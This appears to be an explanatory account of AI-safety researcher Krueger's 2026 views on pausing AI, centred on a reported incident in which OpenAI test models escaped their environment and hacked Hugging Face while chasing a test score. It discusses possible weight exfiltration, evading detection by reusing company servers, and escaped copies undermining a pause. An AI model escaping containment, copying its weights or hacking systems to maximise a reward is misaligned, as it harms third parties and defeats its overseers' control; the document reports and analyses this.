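On 5 July 2026 Krueger disagreed with Mowshowitz, a fellow pessimist, who had welcomed the return of Anthropic's model Fable after a withdrawal of some weeks. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI and had spoken at the March protest, criticised Mowshowitz for this. Krueger sided with Elmore in a quote post of her criticism, writing that he wanted the withdrawal to last "a few *years*, minimum". The aggregator Digg named the wrong opponent in its headline about the disagreement. Krueger's post had about 2,500 views when it was recorded.

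Krueger was probably asking for more than the repair of a fault in one product, since that rarely takes years. His demand fits the assurance problem, because if nobody can show that a model is trustworthy, a few weeks will not change that. Even people who fear that AI will end badly can disagree sharply about a release. Someone who wants much stricter control of AI may still be glad to have a particular model back if they think its benefits outweigh the risk it adds, whereas Krueger sees each release as part of the race he wants to end.

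Keeping Fable off the market would not have ended that race by itself. Other companies would have kept selling their models, and Fable's developer might still have used it to build the next one, which Krueger says no one should be doing. The demand makes more sense as a small part of the worldwide ban than as a policy for one company.

The previous month, the researcher Janus had argued that a pause would raise the risk from AI. Janus was not addressing Krueger, but if correct, the argument would undermine Krueger's whole programme. Whether a pause would raise the risk depends on the kind of pause. If only one careful company stops, as in a long withdrawal of Fable alone, less careful companies can overtake it. If every company stops training but chip factories keep running, the stockpiled chips could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards.

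Krueger's full proposal does better against both. An international agreement would bind the less careful companies too, and dismantling the supply chain would keep a stockpile from growing. A pause could also slow safety research by leaving it without new models to study, but that would matter less to his plan than to those of most supporters of a pause, because he mainly wants the time for social reform.

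The proposal is weakest before it takes effect. Negotiating a treaty to close the world's chip factories would probably take years, and developers who saw it coming would have a strong incentive to buy chips and train the largest models they could before the deadline. A secret project that survived the ban would have little competition. Krueger would presumably answer that waiting makes both problems worse. That is true if a ban is coming anyway, but it doesn't help if governments start the process and fail to finish it.

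## July to December 2026: responses to incidents, resignations and slowdown plans

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some observers praised the company for its frankness, but Krueger said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," adding that he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the remark without giving its source. It was probably a post on X, since several of the article's other quotations came from there.

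Praising companies for admitting incidents may matter more than Krueger allowed, because a company that gets the same reaction whether or not it admits an incident has less reason to admit the next one. But his complaint was about the testing itself, and admitting an incident afterwards doesn't make the testing safer.

### Whether a copy escaped

Krueger soon decided that he had asked for too little. In *…but have the weights left the server?* (2026), a newsletter essay also posted on LessWrong, he wrote that OpenAI had not noticed the escape for days, and that the model might have made a copy of itself that was still running on somebody else's computer. A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Krueger wanted OpenAI to show that no copy had got out, and people to demand the same after every such escape.

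He was embarrassed that he had not said this immediately. He had held back because a copy did not seem all that likely to him and he did not want to look alarmist or ignorant. This was a small example of the self-censorship he had earlier described mostly in other researchers.

Krueger pointed out that other safety-critical industries demand failure rates like one in a million and detailed safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He thought AI companies could not produce such a case for their systems in general, so they should not be building them. But he thought OpenAI could at least answer the narrower question about copies by giving independent experts as much evidence as possible.

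One LessWrong commenter called the request a non sequitur because nobody had disclosed or even suggested a theft of weights. Krueger replied that in many earlier experiments AI systems had tried to copy their weights elsewhere. He asked whether the commenter was assuming that OpenAI would know about a theft and disclose it. He saw little reason to trust the company to do so, because it had missed the escape for days and its chief executive had "a known honesty problem". He gave no evidence for that accusation in the thread.

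The commenter did think OpenAI would know. To reach its weights, a model would have to get through much more of the company's own infrastructure, and it would set off more alarms there than it had by leaving the test environment. The commenter was less sure that OpenAI would disclose a theft, but thought the incident had not made one any more likely than before:

P(weights copied | this incident) ≈ P(weights copied)

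This holds only if the company keeps the weights well away from the machines on which it tests models. Krueger asked how this separation would work, and said he did not know computer security well. A talk at Black Hat, a security conference, had given him the impression that the model gained control of the machine it was running on.

Another commenter said that usually one computer runs the model, a second tracks the agent's work and a third executes the code the model writes. Controlling the third computer gives no direct access to the weights on the first, and companies also limit how much data can leave the first. "The machine it was running on" could mean the first computer or the third, and Krueger's worry is much stronger if it means the first.

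However, most of this was reasoning about how a sensible company would arrange its computers. A commenter who expected OpenAI to guard its weights closely, because they would be so valuable to competitors, admitted that the separation was a guess. Another wrote that it would also have seemed reasonable, but wrong, to assume that OpenAI was closely watching a model with most of its safeguards removed. This is the best argument for Krueger's side, because it holds even if the theft was unlikely, as long as outsiders have already been wrong about what OpenAI was doing.

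Krueger agreed that a theft was unlikely. "It doesn't matter if we don't think it's likely," he wrote, because OpenAI had to show with very high confidence that it had not happened. The disagreement was about the burden of proof. Likelihood matters to how much effort a check deserves, but this check would take little effort compared with the harm it guards against, since OpenAI was already investigating and had committed to publishing a technical report.

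Krueger had also claimed that nobody else was making this demand. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had asked for the release of the agents' traces, the records of what they did. Krueger answered that he had already mentioned calls for transparency, and that Delangue had not asked for proof that no copy existed. Fortune (2026) reported a similar call from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company. Schulman wanted a detailed transcript, but his top questions included whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had rationalised its behaviour. Krueger's narrow claim fits both cases, though publishing everything would have partly answered his question too.

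He doubted it would go far enough. He asked whether the logs could settle the matter and whether anything could have tampered with them, and noted that OpenAI seemed to be relying heavily on AI in its investigation. These are fair questions, but they make his demand much harder to satisfy. If any log might be false and any analysis done with AI is suspect, OpenAI may never be able to prove that nothing escaped. The essay's standard, enough evidence to convince independent experts, is better than the outright proof he asked for in the comments, because someone outside the company can decide when it has been met. A reader of the newsletter suggested that legislators could make independent forensic access a condition of operating at this scale.

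### What an escaped copy could do

Another commenter expected escaped AI systems to become a nuisance like computer viruses, doing damage without taking over. The commenter argued that they would not be superintelligent and could not improve themselves faster than the systems inside AI companies. Krueger replied that they might still lead to a takeover "by making it impossible to pause development". He wrote elsewhere on LessWrong that stopping a loose rogue AI from improving itself or taking over would require tracking down or containing every copy.

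Krueger's plan for a pause depends on having few companies and few places to inspect. A treaty would not bind an escaped copy of an AI model, but the copy would still need hardware. A newsletter reader thought that anyone who owned enough of the right memory to run a large model would probably notice something using it all. Getting rid of advanced chips, as Krueger proposes, would also leave an escaped system with fewer places to run. An escaped copy is therefore a bigger problem for a pause in which companies only promise to stop training than for the one he wants.

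His demand may also have been too narrow. One commenter pointed out that a system could persist without moving its weights, by continuing to use the company's own servers without permission. OpenAI could then truthfully report that the weights had never left its servers.

### "Rogue" systems and warning shots

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue", which Krueger had used in the first line of his essay. According to Common Dreams, Khlaaf wrote on X that such language leads to groupthink, because people cannot tell autonomy from a faulty reward function in a system doing a task its developers gave it. OpenAI had told the models to score as well as possible on a test of their hacking abilities, and they tried to overcome any obstacle to a higher score.

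Khlaaf was right that the incident doesn't require a machine with ambitions of its own, but neither does Krueger's argument. He had used "rogue" for a system that no longer obeys anyone, and these models were in one sense following their instructions while breaking out of the limits set for them. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, said that the model had wanted to do well on an exam and that hacking the company was the easiest way. If a badly specified task is enough to produce a break-in, people should worry about ordinary tasks as well as hostile machines. Khlaaf's point does affect the remedy, since better test environments and rewards might prevent a repeat, whereas Krueger thinks that companies should not be building such systems at all.

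Many experts called the incident a warning shot, meaning an event alarming enough to make people act before something worse happens. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that it should be a wake-up call because no human was in the loop, nobody had intended it and it had caused real harm. Some security experts had thought governments would not act without a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979.

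Krueger thought the warnings were clear well before July. In a March commentary on rogue agents, also for Fortune, Krueger (2026) wrote that the signs were "no longer subtle" and that the public had to demand protection from the companies and from government. He later published a LessWrong post titled *Warning Shots: A Theory*. In his essay about the weights, he described how a warning can be wasted. He argued that people were treating the incident as over because nobody had demanded proof that no copy escaped. That may overstate the effect of one missing demand, since OpenAI still owed the public a technical report and many people were calling for regulation.

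### The September slowdown plans

Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the incident helped the letter attract signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They wanted the means of slowing down to be prepared, but did not ask anyone to stop.

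Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. They thought the United States might do well to start alone and seek international agreement later. In response to the usual worry about China, they argued that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

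Jacob Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal. Other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Donald Trump "vehemently" opposed the executives' calls for action, The Canadian Press reported in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

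Amodei called for regulation as well as restraint by companies. He wanted to spend the time gained on safety research, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

This was close to what Krueger had wanted chief executives to say at the time of the March protest. He told Vennavally-Rao of CTV on 14 September that calls to slow down were "very, very welcome". But he disagreed with various details of the plans, thought they were "not going far enough, fast enough", and wanted a moratorium instead.

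BNN Bloomberg headlined the interview with the claim that human extinction was "just a matter of time" if the slowdown did not go far enough. That is stronger than Krueger's January estimate that it "could be more likely than not". One possible interpretation is that AI carries a fixed risk of extinction every year, so the chance of survival shrinks as it does with the repeated gambles in his 2023 article. At 1% a year, it drops to a half after 69 years and keeps falling towards zero. A slowdown that halved the yearly risk would extend the 69 years to about 138, but the chance of survival would still fall towards zero.

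Supporters of a slowdown can answer that the risk need not stay fixed. If it began at 1% and safety research halved it every year, the total risk over all future years would be only about 2%. The total therefore depends on whether the extra time makes AI safer faster than new capabilities make it more dangerous. Amodei's plan assumes that research can achieve this, but Krueger doubts it can do so in time. Gan lists a monthly risk ceiling among the AI Futures Project's proposals. That ceiling would have the weakness Krueger fears unless regulators kept lowering it.

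Gan's own model gives some idea of how much slowing AI development without stopping it might achieve. In it, an AI company divides its computing power among research on more capable AI, safety research and customers, while a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe. Diverting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% when Gan assumed a high risk at full speed, and from 25% to 14% with a lower assumed risk. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut research on more capable AI, the best reduced the probability by at most one further percentage point.

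These figures come from Gan's assumptions, since nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Two people could still read the same plan very differently, because someone who starts at 25% sees a large improvement, while someone who starts at 75% still thinks catastrophe is slightly more likely than not. The model cannot test Krueger's alternative, an indefinite halt, because it limits how long the regulator may delay any new capability.

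### How much power a ban would give governments

Krueger wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", with governments, above all those of the United States and China, doing most of the enforcement. Mattila, who interviewed him for the magazine Merion West, describes himself as a sceptic of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, and in his title he asks whether the aim is to prevent an apocalypse or to grab political power. According to Mattila, Krueger has called many of the methods for studying AI's risks and preparing for the worst "silly" and "BS", although he helped to found a British government institute for that work.

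The objection is serious. A government that can decide who may build or use powerful AI could favour its allies, or exempt its own army and intelligence services. The United States and China also have the most to gain from cheating. Krueger's plan for chips, which he described to Mattila's readers as the most robust way to stop the race, has an advantage here over licences, which leave the powerful systems in existence and let officials choose who gets them. Closing the factories and getting rid of the chips would leave less for anyone, including the state, to control.

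The plan would still require inspections and perhaps some monitoring of former chip workers, and these powers could grow if chips proved easy to hide. A government could also close civilian factories while secretly keeping a stockpile of chips, which would increase its power relative to everyone else. Krueger's fear that a few people could use AI to seize power is therefore a reason to verify what governments do as strictly as what companies do.

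### How far his responses travelled

There is little sign that Krueger played a large part in the enormous September debate. His quote post about Fable in July had about 2,500 views when it was recorded, while Coxon's resignation post drew roughly 40,000 times as many. The comparison is uneven because Coxon was announcing news and Krueger was commenting on someone else's. Krueger's essay about the weights received two reader comments on his newsletter, though the LessWrong copy set off a longer argument. Lifland and colleagues' August post received 31 comments on the same newsletter platform.

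News outlets probably did more than his own account to spread his views. Common Dreams reported his reaction to OpenAI within days, and BNN Bloomberg and CTV both carried his September interview, CTV under the headline *'State of emergency'* (2026). In October and November, the aggregator Digg listed him as a source on several AI stories, which suggests that he was still posting regularly about the industry. The listings do not show what he wrote or how many people read it.
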